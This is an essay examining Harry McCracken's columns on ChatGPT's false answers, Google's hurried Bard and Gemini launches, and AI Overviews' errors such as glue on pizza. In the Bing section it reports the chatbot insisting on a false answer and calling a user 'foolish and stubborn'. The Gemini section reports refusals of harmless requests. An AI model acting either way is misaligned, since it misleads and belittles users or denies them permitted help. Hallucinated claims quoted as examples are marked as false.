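# Harry McCracken on Google's AI race: Bard, Gemini and AI Overviews

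## McCracken's test of ChatGPT and his view of Google's early caution

Harry McCracken is a technology journalist who wrote about Google's response to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. In a January 2023 column, he found it understandable that Google was keeping similar technology out of its search engine. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within weeks. In May 2024, McCracken wrote a column about the absurd answers in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries Google had begun showing above some search results. Both columns discuss answers that are fluent but false.

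McCracken joined the business magazine Fast Company as technology editor in 2014, a month after resigning from Time, Talking Biz News reported. He is now its global technology editor and, according to IFA Berlin's *Archived Speakers*, writes its Plugged In newsletter. In a biography on his own site, McCracken says he spent almost fourteen years at PC World, where he rose to editor in chief, and then started the site Technologizer in 2008. It was part of Time.com while he was an editor at large there. He also mentions that many years ago he edited Animato, a magazine about cartoons, which has some bearing on how he tested ChatGPT.

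### How ChatGPT produced an answer

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" of its work on large language models, the Deccan Herald noted. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next words, which lets it answer questions in fluent prose. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months, which took TikTok nine months.

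When a user types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. It picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

The probabilities come from patterns in the training text. Scientific American illustrated this with a toy model that learns from seven sentences about bears. Four of them begin with "Bears are", and three of those four read "Bears are secretly robots." A model that only counted how often each ending appeared would therefore give the false one a probability of three in four, without using any information about what bears are.

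Real models generalise as well as count, so they can write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, including citations and laws that have the right form but don't exist. False statements that a model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations, and they are most common on topics with little published material. According to *ChatGPT and Excel* (2023), the chatbot was right most of the time on common problems with published solutions, but on scarcer topics it put together answers from similar material. When it listed the ten most cited papers in one research field, the first two entries were close to real papers and the other eight were made up. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) reported the same problem in law, where ChatGPT could answer a question with legal provisions that no legislature had passed.

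OpenAI also used human trainers. *Collections* (2023), an essay on the blog ACOUP, reports that they wrote suitable answers to sample prompts and ranked several of the model's responses from best to worst. OpenAI then adjusted the model towards the answers that people preferred. This made its replies clearer and more obliging, but ChatGPT still had nothing to check a sentence against, because at this stage it did not search the web or retrieve stored documents, as *Writing with ChatGPT* explains. An analysis that PBS published drew the distinction that matters for McCracken's column, between producing plausible sentences, which the system is designed to do, and producing true ones.

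### Questions to which he already knew the answers

The column is Fast Company's *If ChatGPT doesn’t get a better grasp of facts, nothing else matters*. The version on the magazine's Middle East site has no byline or date. It mentions that ChatGPT had been public for six weeks, which places it in mid-January 2023. McCracken is a former editor of Animato, so the column's knowledgeable treatment of animation history supports his authorship but doesn't prove it.

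McCracken tested ChatGPT on subjects he knew well, so that he could recognise mistakes without looking anything up. He repeatedly asked it, "What was the first TV cartoon?" and got a different wrong answer each time. One was *The Flintstones*, a real programme from 1960 that was far from the first. Another was *New Adventures of Pinocchio*, which NBC had supposedly shown in 1949. A third was *The Adventures of Peg o' the Ring*, for which ChatGPT gave an exact air date in April 1933 and named the famous animator Max Fleischer as the maker. A work of that name exists, but it is a live-action cinema serial from 1916, and Fleischer had nothing to do with it. ChatGPT also offered a 1930 film called *The Creation* and, for 1929, *The Funk Popilin Show*, which is imaginary. McCracken admitted that he did not know how the bot had come up with that one.

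The conventional answer is *Crusader Rabbit*, which appeared in 1950. ChatGPT mentioned it in passing a couple of times. McCracken conceded that a couple of earlier programmes also have a claim to the title, but none of the answers ChatGPT proposed was among them.

McCracken's other example is less funny but probably more important. ChatGPT told him that John Sculley, a former chief executive of Apple, was responsible for the iPod, which Apple released eight years after Sculley had left. This answer contains no suspicious name like Funk Popilin. The man, the company and the product are all real, and only the link between them is false, so the answer looks plausible enough for readers to accept. McCracken saw other errors that were similarly easy to miss. ChatGPT muddled the order of events, merged people with similar careers, and fell back on vague statements that require no knowledge of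 the topic.

McCracken's questions show that ChatGPT made errors and that someone with the right knowledge could catch them, but not how common the errors were. He doesn't say in the column how many questions he asked or how many ChatGPT got right, and the early history of television animation is the kind of thinly documented subject on which a language model is most likely to invent things. His statement that ChatGPT was wrong far more often than "occasionally" is therefore an impression, not a measured error rate.

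Larger tests from the period had more mixed results. *Evaluating the accuracy and relevance of ChatGPT responses to frequently asked questions* tested ChatGPT on 50 common questions about knee replacement, and all the assessors rated 44 of the answers accurate or very accurate. Although much has been published on these questions, the other six answers, about one in eight, did not meet that standard, and people may act on what they read.

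McCracken's sample was tiny, but others also got shifting answers from ChatGPT on subjects besides cartoons. Poynter (2023) described an experiment in which the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave ChatGPT 40 claims that its reporters had already rated. Asking the same question twice sometimes produced two different verdicts. When The Washington Times (2023) asked where Henry Clay, then US Secretary of State, had fought a duel in 1826, ChatGPT apologised six times and named seven wrong places, the last three after the reporter had told it which side of the Potomac River to look on.

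### From a wrong answer to a false record

Much commentary at the time dealt with students who might hand in ChatGPT's work as their own, but McCracken worried more about people who would use it honestly for research. Because its answers were clear, well organised and mostly accurate, their mistakes didn't stand out. Some readers would know enough to spot them, but he doubted that anyone would bother to check. Readers who missed the errors would pass them on, and with enough repetition the errors would become very hard to remove from the record. He suggested that a rogue engineer who set out to poison our shared knowledge might build something like ChatGPT.

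McCracken's test supports only the first part of this argument. Questioning a chatbot doesn't show what readers do with its answers, so for the rest he relied on his sense of how people behave. There was already some evidence on his side that even people whose job was to check could miss errors. Reason (2023) recounted that human editors at the technology site CNET had missed errors in machine-written articles, and that fake biomedical abstracts by ChatGPT fooled scientific reviewers about a third of the time. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) went further than McCracken, warning that even a knowledgeable expert could find the inaccuracies hard to detect. If so, his test would understate the problem, since he could report only the mistakes he caught. Omissions are especially easy to miss. A reporter at Game File noticed that a confidently worded list from ChatGPT lacked a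 Super Mario title, but only because he knew it belonged there.

The last step, that errors become nearly impossible to remove, is harder to judge. CNET corrected its articles once the mistakes came to light. Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* reported that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too few were correct. The article treated the flood of these answers as a threat to the site's existence, with more than 30 million questions and answers at stake. But the ban also shows that people who maintain a record attentively can protect it.

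McCracken's fear applies better to cases where nobody controls the false statement. Willison (2025) relayed the case of Soundslice, a sheet-music service whose users kept trying to import guitar notation in a format it did not support because ChatGPT had told them it did. The company found it easier to build the feature than to get the chatbot to stop recommending it.

### What he conceded to OpenAI

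McCracken credited OpenAI with playing down expectations of ChatGPT. He quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called it "a preview of progress" with much left to do on truthfulness. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) reproduced OpenAI's published list of limitations, which included "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Altman also warned people against relying on ChatGPT for anything important, according to Fortune (2023).

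McCracken thought a warning label suited an experiment, but he worried that ChatGPT might not remain one for long. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI and was reportedly considering another $10 billion. It planned to build the technology into products such as Word and its search engine, Bing. McCracken hoped that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, would bring a breakthrough in accuracy before those features went live.

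GPT-4 did turn out to be better. *ChatGPT and Excel* cites an accountant who gave the same professional exam paper to both versions. The older one failed with 42 per cent and the newer one passed with 78. *Practical Applications of Large Language Models for Health Care Professionals and Scientists* reports significantly fewer hallucinations from ChatGPT 4.0 than from version 3.5, although the newer version could also search the web, which may explain some of the improvement. A score of 78 per cent is much better, but it still leaves room for many errors like the one about Sculley.

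In the meantime, McCracken recommended uses that didn't require ChatGPT to be strictly accurate. He liked its answer when another journalist asked which styles of shoe every man should own (oxfords, loafers, sneakers and Chelsea boots), because anyone can judge such a list and a bad one does no harm. A colleague of his had ChatGPT write bedtime stories with his own children as the heroes. Such stories are meant to be made up, so false details in them do no harm either.

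Some observers thought this was the right way to see the technology in general, and that quizzing it on facts missed the point. The PBS analysis argued that people already had a good fact-finding service in Google, and that ChatGPT's value lay elsewhere. Nathaniel Lovin of the Technology Policy Institute told The Washington Times that trivia isn't really what language models do, and that they work better when asked to extract something from a text the user supplies. This is sensible advice for users, and McCracken's own recommendations are similar. But it does not address his worry, because people were going to ask factual questions anyway, and Microsoft was about to put the technology in a search engine, which people use mainly to ask such questions.

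### "Skittish" about search

In the column's only sentence about Google, McCracken wrote that it was "small wonder" the company was "skittish about incorporating anything similar into its search engine", and noted that its own researchers had invented the transformer, the technology that made ChatGPT possible. A transformer, the T in ChatGPT, is a neural network that relates each word in a passage to the others as it predicts what follows. Google had also announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the public as a chatbot. Its hesitation was therefore unlikely to stem from a lack of know-how.

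The sentence comes directly after the passage about errors that spread and stick, and its meaning depends on that position. McCracken was saying that a company with a search engine had good reason to be nervous about a system that makes things up. He did not explain why errors matter more in search, but they do because people use Google to find out what is true, often to check something they have heard elsewhere.

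McCracken's column contains no interview with anyone at Google and no account of the company's deliberations, so it is evidence of what he thought a reasonable motive would be, not of what the motive was. Cost, legal risk or a wish to protect advertising revenue could have produced the same reluctance, and he did not weigh them. He also did not argue that Google was right to wait, or say how long it should. His use of the word "skittish" suggests he was not defending the company's prudence. He expected chatbots to change the world but wanted them to be accurate first.

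Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, less than a month after McCracken's column and in the same week as new search chatbots from Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu. Fortune (2023) attributed the rush to ChatGPT's popularity. On 13 February, Fortune reported that Google's search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, had warned publicly about chatbot errors. The warning shows that Google's management knew of the problem, but because it came after the Bard announcement, it does not establish whether the problem had caused Google's earlier hesitation.

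## Google's hurried launch of Bard and its renaming as Gemini

According to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI chief Jeff Dean told staff in December 2022 that the company had capabilities similar to ChatGPT's. They said moving too quickly would be a major "reputational risk" because Google was so much larger than OpenAI. A few weeks later, in January 2023, McCracken guessed at a similar motive for Google's caution, though he worried about harm to public knowledge rather than to Google.

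Google was already becoming less cautious. The New York Times reported the same month that its management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, allegedly came out of semi-retirement to respond, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft just bungled its $13 billion debut of AI-powered Bing*. In January, Google told employees to speed up work on a rival, and they intensively tested several chatbots, including one called "Apprentice Bard". Google had kept LaMDA from the public for well over a year, but it announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out.

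### Three days in February

On the morning of Monday 6 February 2023, a "rather harried-sounding" Google press officer phoned Mark Sullivan, a senior writer at Fast Company, to say that Google would announce a chatbot within a couple of hours. Sullivan had never heard of it. Microsoft had a big announcement scheduled for the next day, and in Fast Company's *We need to talk about Microsoft and Google’s underwhelming chatbot debuts* he inferred that Google was responding to it. Google had not confirmed this to him, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise, because the public could not use the chatbot yet. Google described Bard as "an experimental AI service, powered by LaMDA" (quoted in The Present Age's *The Ad for Google's New AI Chatbot is a Reminder*) and gave access only to "trusted testers".

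On Tuesday, Microsoft showed new versions of its Bing search engine and Edge browser that used OpenAI's technology. Few people used either product, and Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft hoped to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers. Google held its own event in Paris on Wednesday, where one executive could not demonstrate a new feature of Google Lens, the company's image search tool, because she could not find the phone it was running on.

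### What Bard said about the telescope

Google's promotional material for Bard included an animation in which someone asks which new discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope took "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". Astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile photographed such a planet, 2M1207b, in 2004, and the Webb telescope launched in December 2021.

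NASA had, however, announced the Webb telescope's own first picture of a planet outside the solar system in September 2022. Bard may have turned "the first by Webb" into "the first ever". Nobody outside Google can confirm this, but it would be a typical mistake for a system that produces likely sentences. Bard's claim was also as easy to believe as ChatGPT's answer about John Sculley and the iPod.

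Astronomers Grant Tremblay of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics and Bruce Macintosh of the University of California corrected the claim on Twitter. Macintosh had helped to photograph planets outside the solar system years before the Webb telescope's launch. Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday.

The error was in material that Google had sent to Sullivan and other journalists on Monday, though later accounts often placed it in a live session. Prakash (2023), in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*, placed it in Bard's demo, and TechRadar's *Hands on* said Bard answered a question wrongly "during its launch". The mistake is more embarrassing in prepared material because Google's staff, who could not have checked a live answer before the audience saw it, had the chance to check this one and either didn't or missed the error. A Google spokesperson responded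 that the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. MIT Technology Review, quoted by beSpacific, blamed the loss on the factual error. Fortune reported an 8 per cent fall and attributed it to both the error and a Paris event that offered few new details. Investors had also just watched Microsoft present a rival product, so the $100 billion loss is a poor measure of the error's effect.

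Microsoft's presentation also contained errors. About a week later, an engineer, Dmitri Brereton, showed that Bing had misreported figures from the clothing company Gap's financial results in the demonstration. The audience had not noticed, and there was no comparable fall in Microsoft's shares. Popular Science's *Microsoft’s take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy* reported that Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor at New York University, thought Microsoft had released its technology far too early.

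### McCracken's argument with Bing

McCracken wrote up his first impressions of the new Bing that month, as Sullivan mentions in his column. Another colleague, Chris Morris, describes one of McCracken's tests in Fast Company's *Microsoft’s new Bing AI chatbot is already insulting and gaslighting users* (2023). McCracken again chose a subject he knew well, asking Bing about the history of his own high school. When he pointed out a mistake, the chatbot refused to admit it. "You are only making yourself look foolish and stubborn," it replied, and it called the argument "pointless and frustrating".

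Morris doesn't say what the disputed fact was, so readers can't check whether McCracken was right. But another user had a similar dispute with Bing over a fact anyone can check. Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and cited its access to the web and the calendar as evidence.

Bing should have done better than the ChatGPT that McCracken had tested in January, because it could search the web and ran on an early version of GPT-4, the model he had been hoping for. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing was using GPT-4. These exchanges show that searching the web did not stop Bing from defending a false answer, though they don't show how often it was wrong.

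A chatbot predicts its next reply from the conversation so far, including its own mistakes. Once it has stated something firmly, it can become likely to defend the statement, and a long quarrel gives it more argumentative text to continue from. Microsoft found that long sessions could confuse Bing, and in mid-February it limited sessions to five exchanges.

Some of Bing's other bad answers were merely useless. When a Fast Company reporter asked it to summarise a document, it gave advice on how to summarise documents without reading them. A Microsoft employee who tried the same with a NASA paper on dark matter got similar advice.

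### Sullivan's case for sitting the week out

Sullivan concluded that Google should have ignored Microsoft's event. Google already used language models behind the scenes to work out what people meant by their searches, and he thought the models were more useful for that than for writing the results. He would have liked Google to keep expanding this work and to offer a chatbot to those who wanted one, which he thought it was on course to do until ChatGPT made it panic.

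Sullivan also argued that Microsoft had more to gain and less to lose than Google. Gaining a percentage point or two of the search market would be a big win for Microsoft, and Bing had few users to lose if its chatbot embarrassed the company. Google already dominated search, so it had little to gain from a hasty announcement. He thought Google could have left it to Microsoft to show the public that chatbots get facts wrong, but Google ended up doing so itself.

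Sullivan doubted that many people would move to Bing, and he was right. By the end of 2023, Bing's share of the world search market had risen by less than a percentage point, according to the analytics firm StatCounter. So Google would probably have lost little to Microsoft by staying quiet that week. The case for waiting longer is weaker, because the product that had alarmed Google was ChatGPT, and people were using it without using Bing.

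Some Google employees shared Sullivan's view of the launch. Fortune (2023) reported that one called it "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy" at a staff meeting. Pichai rejected the premise and said Google had been working on AI for a long time. Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, answered another critical question by saying that Bard "has not launched" and that Google was still testing it. He had a point, since no ordinary user had yet received a false answer from Bard. But the announcement alone caused the reputational damage that Pichai and Dean had feared in December.

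### Bard as an experiment

Google's better defence is how it released Bard. On 21 March 2023 it opened a sign-up list in the United States and Britain. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), written by two Google vice presidents, again called Bard an "early experiment". Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and a pop-up warned users that it would not always get everything right. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard on topic.

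Bard often gave several drafts of an answer, which may have reminded users that no single version was authoritative. A "Google it" button suggested searches and opened them in a new tab so people could check Bard's answers. Google presented the chatbot as a complement to its search engine and kept the two separate. This time Google also showed a mistake on purpose. Bard had given the scientific name of the ZZ plant, a common houseplant, as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas*, and Hsiao and Collins corrected it to *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*.

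These measures partly address McCracken's January complaint, since Google kept the warning label and the separation from search. But the button left the checking to users, and he had doubted that they would do any. The houseplant example supports his doubt, since few people who wanted a plant for a dark corner would look up its Latin name.

Early reviewers were fairly kind. Liedtke (2023), in *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, found that Bard answered some questions well, made errors on others and described itself as imperfect. Google seemed to have deliberately made it tame to protect the company's reputation for trustworthiness. TechRadar's reviewer liked Bard's speed and design, and thought Google had been right to hold it back until it was ready.

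Google called its approach "bold and responsible", without specifying which took priority when the two conflicted. In Fox Business' *Google Bard lead debunks ‘natural fear’ of AI's development*, Krawczyk said it was natural to fear things that people don't understand deeply. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. If many testers shared that view, Google put boldness ahead of responsibility. One message can't establish that they did, and the caps and warnings show that responsibility had some influence.

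Google then quickly widened access. On 10 May it opened Bard in English to 180 countries and said it would build the technology into its search engine, according to Curto News' *Google opens Bard artificial intelligence chatbot to 180 countries*. In July the head of Google's British business, Debbie Weinstein, was still advising people not to rely on Bard for accurate information, according to Prakash. The work on search led to AI Overviews the following year.

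Other critics thought Google was too timid. In February 2023 Fortune described the company as playing catch-up. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, argued that Google was the one company that could make a universal assistant, but questioned whether it was willing to risk everything to do so. This criticism is compatible with Sullivan's. Google could have spent 2021 and 2022 testing LaMDA with small groups of outsiders, as it tested Bard in 2023. It would then have had less reason to hurry when a competitor appeared.

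### From Bard to Gemini

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a family of models trained on text, images, sound and video. It came in three sizes, and Google put the middle one, Gemini Pro, into Bard the same day. The publicity again caused trouble, this time because of Google's editing rather than an oversight like the telescope error. A video appeared to show Gemini talking with someone in real time about drawings and objects on a table, but Google had produced the exchange with still images and written prompts, and had shortened the waiting times.

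On 8 February 2024, a year and two days after announcing Bard, Google dropped the name and called the chatbot Gemini as well. It released an Android app that day and promised to add Gemini to its iPhone search app within weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that the old voice assistant would remain, but that executives expected Gemini to become the main way people used such technology. Google also began charging $19.99 a month for a version with its largest model, which made it harder to present the chatbot as an experiment. McCracken's known comment on the renaming is a joke on X about the EU outlawing name changes.

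Two weeks later Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Users had asked for historical figures and received images that included Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google's search chief, Prabhakar Raghavan, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of a footballer probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. It had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

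These errors had a different origin from Bard's claim about the telescope. Google had added a safeguard against one kind of bias, and that safeguard produced false pictures. A few trial requests for historical scenes would probably have helped, but more safeguards of that kind would not have. Pichai told staff that the results were unacceptable, according to a Fortune headline from the end of February. Stratechery blamed the company's culture and argued that fixing it would require change from the top. Google did not start restoring images of people until August 2024, starting with paying subscribers.

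## How AI Overviews went wrong and what McCracken concluded

On 10 May 2023, the day Google opened Bard to 180 countries, it also announced an experiment with machine-written answers in its search engine. Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* called the experiment Search Generative Experience, or SGE, and gave the example of a question about whether a family with a dog and children under three should visit Bryce Canyon or Arches, two national parks in Utah. SGE would write a short summary at the top of the results, with links to supporting pages and suggestions for what to ask next.

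Google promised to be "responsible and deliberate". At first SGE was available only in English, in the United States, to people who signed up through Search Labs, Google's programme for early experiments. The first volunteers got access from 25 May, as Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary announced in *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (2023).

That October, *A new way to search with generative AI* (Venkatachary, 2023) described the precautions Google had taken. The company had found that giving a model more freedom to write fluent prose also produced more inaccuracies. Human evaluators trusted fluent answers more and caught fewer of their errors. Google therefore deliberately made SGE stiff. It was not supposed to use the first person or express opinions, so it was unlikely to argue with users as Bing had. Google also intended SGE to show no summary for data voids, which are topics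 with little serious material. Venkatachary listed one known limitation in which SGE found a suitable page but misread it slightly, changing its meaning.

Google had described the main causes of its embarrassment seven months before it happened. It had also found evidence for McCracken's worry that people overlook mistakes in clear prose.

On 14 May 2024, Google began showing the summaries to everyone in the United States under a new name, AI Overviews. Elizabeth (Liz) Reid, who ran Google's search business, said in *Generative AI in Search* (2024) that people had already used them billions of times in the experiment. She expected hundreds of millions of people to have access that week and more than a billion by the end of the year. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that the summaries appeared on fewer searches than before, whereas SGE had once responded to almost anything. The people who saw them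 had not volunteered for an experiment, yet Google labelled the summaries experimental and offered no way to switch them off. Google's help page still gives none, although a "Web" filter shows plain links after a search.

### How Google makes an overview

When someone types a query, Google's systems first determine whether an overview would add anything to the ordinary results. Often they show none, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. Otherwise, the search engine finds relevant pages in its index and may run several related searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, Google's current guidance gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as examples of these searches. A version of Gemini customised for search then writes a summary using text from those pages. Google places the summary above the usual links and adds links to the supporting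 pages.

This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In 2024, a Google spokesperson would not confirm that AI Overviews used it, but Chirag Shah, a search specialist at the University of Washington, said in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong* that it was highly likely. Google now confirms that AI Overviews uses the method.

The retrieved pages give the model relevant text to work from, which ChatGPT lacked when McCracken tested it on cartoons. The model still writes one word after another, but the text makes a supported answer more likely, and the model can link to its sources. However, the model must summarise the pages correctly, and the search engine must find good ones, because even a faithful summary of a bad page will be bad.

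### Glue on pizza

One of the first answers to go viral was for the search "cheese not sticking to pizza". Gruber (2024) reproduced the overview, which first recommended mixing cheese into the sauce, supposedly to moisten the cheese and dry out the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* quoted its other suggestion, "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue".

The glue suggestion came from an 11-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* found the original comment, whose author promised that glue would "add a little unique flavor" and preferred Elmer's school glue. Futurism pointed out that the top comment in the same thread, "Too much sauce, bro," offered a more useful diagnosis.

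Google's search engine had found a discussion of the right problem. According to Shah, the joke looked relevant to the query, and the model had no step for checking whether relevant material was correct. On Reddit, a reader would have seen the commenter's silly username, the remark about flavour and the other replies. The overview kept the instruction and left out these clues. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 used this case, among others, to argue that such summaries break the relationship between reader and writer.

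404 Media connected the answer to Google's deal to pay Reddit $60 million a year. The deal may have encouraged Google to rely on Reddit, but the error could have happened without it, because the thread was on the public web, where a search engine could find it.

### A rock a day

The other famous answer was to the query "how many rocks should i eat". According to the overview, geologists at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended eating at least one small rock a day because rocks contain vitamins and minerals that are important for digestion. The overview added that "some say" regularly eating pebbles is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine.

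The recommendation came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Its article suggested hiding rocks in peanut butter or ice cream and ended with Americans going to hospital after trying to eat boulders. But the overview linked to a copy on the website of ResFrac, a company that makes geological software. ResFrac had posted its copy, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), because The Onion had illustrated the article with a photograph of a geophysicist who advised the company. When Google's overview made the page famous, ResFrac added a greeting to its "AI visitors".

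A system that could identify The Onion as satire could still have failed to detect the satire in a copy on a software company's site. Hardly anyone writes seriously about how many rocks people should eat, so the copy had little competition. Google had sensibly intended to show no summary for such data voids, but its systems had to recognise the void first, and a page that seemed to answer the question directly may have prevented that. The overview then attributed the medical objection to "some", as if geologists and their critics really disagreed about diet.

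### Good pages, wrong answers

AI Overviews made errors based on serious sources as well as jokes. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama, who is in fact a Christian. McCracken described this as "parroting" a fringe claim, but MIT Technology Review traced the answer to a scholarly book, in a chapter whose title posed the idea as a question. Mitchell said the system had exactly reversed the chapter's meaning.

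Google similarly misread a source when asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Its overview credited dead presidents with degrees, including one in 2005 for Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845. Fortune (2024) found that the university's page listed graduates who shared presidents' names. The page was accurate and explained the coincidence.

These cases are more awkward for Google than the answer about glue on pizza, because removing jokes from the source material would have prevented that answer but neither of the misreadings.

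### Reid's explanation

Reid explained the errors in Google's post *AI Overviews*, which Quartz dates to 30 May. She argued that the summaries generally did not hallucinate as chatbots do, because Google had built them to show only information that top web results supported. She said they were usually wrong because the system had misunderstood the query or the language of a page, or because little good information existed.

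This is a fair account of the glue and rocks answers, which both had real sources, but it is less reassuring as a general claim. A model that turns a list of namesakes into a list of presidents has still produced a falsehood that no source contains. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) later reported that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of claims. Delip Rao, an independent researcher, told Quartz that Google could limit bad data by choosing its sites more carefully, but that hallucination had no easy solution.

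Reid said Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It had become better at detecting nonsensical queries that should not produce an overview, and it had limited the use of satire and humour. It had also restricted the use of forum posts and other user-written material that could give misleading advice. Overviews would appear less often for types of query where they had not helped, and Google had tightened its rules for health questions. Reid stressed that these changes covered broad groups of queries, although Google also removed individual answers that broke its content policies.

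Some of this seems to have worked quickly. In June, reporters at Fortune (2024) tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no overview. This shows that Google could stop displaying a notorious answer, but not that the system had become better at recognising a joke.

Reid wrote in her post that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Such violations include harmful or obscene answers. The figure does not measure accuracy, so a harmless but false statement about a children's author would not count. Reid said only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts that Google had long shown above some results, and gave no percentage for either. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* noted that snippets had also been error-prone when Google introduced them.

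### The mistakes that nobody shares

McCracken's Fast Company column, *Google AI’s hilariously bad answers aren’t the big problem*, appeared in the same period and seems to predate Reid's post, since he wrote that Google had not revealed what share of its overviews were poor. He mentioned the glue, the rocks and an overview about cats going to the moon, but he thought people could cope with errors like these because almost anyone can see that they are wrong. He suggested that Google "may have done us a favor" by failing so publicly, because people need reminding that AI-generated material is fallible. The glue answer was a particularly good reminder because understanding it requires no knowledge of computer science.

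As with ChatGPT, McCracken worried more about errors that go unnoticed, whether the answer was wrong or merely incomplete. He gave two examples from his own searches. In one, an overview described *King Grimalken and the Wishbones* as a book by Dr. Seuss. It is a story he published in a magazine, and McCracken could not find any web page that called it a book.

The mistake is small, but it illustrates his point as well as ChatGPT's answer about John Sculley and the iPod did. A parent might spend an evening looking for the book without suspecting the search engine. Reid's explanation also doesn't fit this example well, because the false detail apparently had no source. McCracken's search can't prove that no page contained the detail, but if he was right, the model added the error.

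His other example contained no clear error. He asked, "How do instant cameras work?" and got an overview that left out some critical details, so he gave it a C-. Nobody would share such an answer as a joke, and someone who didn't already understand Polaroid film would have no reason to think anything was missing. McCracken feared the overview could become the world's default explanation if people stopped clicking on the links below it. He believed Google should aim for more than avoiding outright mistakes.

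McCracken doesn't list the missing details, so readers can't check the grade. Any brief summary omits something, which may be fine for a person who wants only the general idea. His criticism is strongest where an omission changes what the reader believes, and the column doesn't establish whether that happened here.

McCracken argued that even a "minuscule percentage" of bad responses would affect millions of people because so many use Google. Google handles billions of searches a day. If a billion of them produced overviews and one in a thousand misled the reader, there would be a million misleading answers daily. Both assumptions are only for illustration, and nobody outside Google could supply the real figures at the time.

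The same multiplication applies to good answers, however. A large number of errors does not by itself show that overviews made people worse informed, since the pages they would otherwise have read also contain mistakes. Settling that would require comparing what people learn with and without the overviews. Still, McCracken's argument shows why a low error rate would not justify dismissing the problem, especially when Google puts the same faulty answer above the alternatives for everyone who asks.

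He attributed Google's willingness to take this risk partly to competition. Many people thought the company was lagging behind OpenAI and Microsoft in turning AI into products, which put it under "tremendous pressure" to add the technology to its services. This was his reading of the market, and he cited no one inside Google. The year of opt-in testing suggests that the company was less hurried than when it announced Bard, though it may still have been under pressure to launch.

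McCracken argued that Google risked seeming too willing to accept poor answers in order to use generative AI, though he did not accuse the company of being indifferent to accuracy. He thought its search engine's reputation was already slightly worn and that tolerating sloppy summaries could damage it further.

### His concessions

McCracken found the vast majority of the AI Overviews he had seen "adequately accurate and clear", and he said that the bizarre ones were not typical. The overviews had far more guardrails than chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. They were short and bland, appeared in addition to the ordinary links, and were often not very different from the old snippets. Given this caution, he thought Google might not have fully expected to make such a poor first impression. He was harsher about Perplexity, a start-up whose AI search engine he found far too prone to hallucination.

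These concessions fit his January 2023 argument that mistakes are harder to spot when most answers are accurate. But they also limit what he could claim, since he had found a couple of flawed answers among many decent ones. Like his test of ChatGPT, this was a personal impression not based on a count.

He also warned that some of the evidence against Google was fake. He called at least one widely shared example, which gave terrible advice to a depressed person, "a pretty obvious hoax". Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza, eat rocks* apparently treated it as real, reporting that an overview "appeared to suggest" jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge to a user who felt depressed. Reid later said that Google had never shown the dangerous answers about depression, smoking while pregnant or leaving dogs in cars that circulated as screenshots.

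McCracken noticed that articles treating the fabricated answer as real still appeared in Google's search results. People had invented the falsehood and others had repeated it without using a language model, but it was the kind of lasting false record he had feared in January 2023.

### Were the bad answers isolated?

Google told the BBC that the errors were "isolated examples", generally from "very uncommon queries", and did not represent most people's experience (*Glue pizza and eat rocks*). This defence has some merit, because people were hunting for absurd answers and sharing those rather than correct ones. Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem* shows that the glue answer was not a one-off, but 17 bad answers are little evidence of how often a feature with hundreds of millions of potential users goes wrong.

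Google also said that some examples were doctored or that it could not reproduce them. Today in Tabs' *Fracking The Web* reported that its writer could reproduce almost all the ones he had seen. Both can be true, since a few famous fakes could circulate among many real mistakes.

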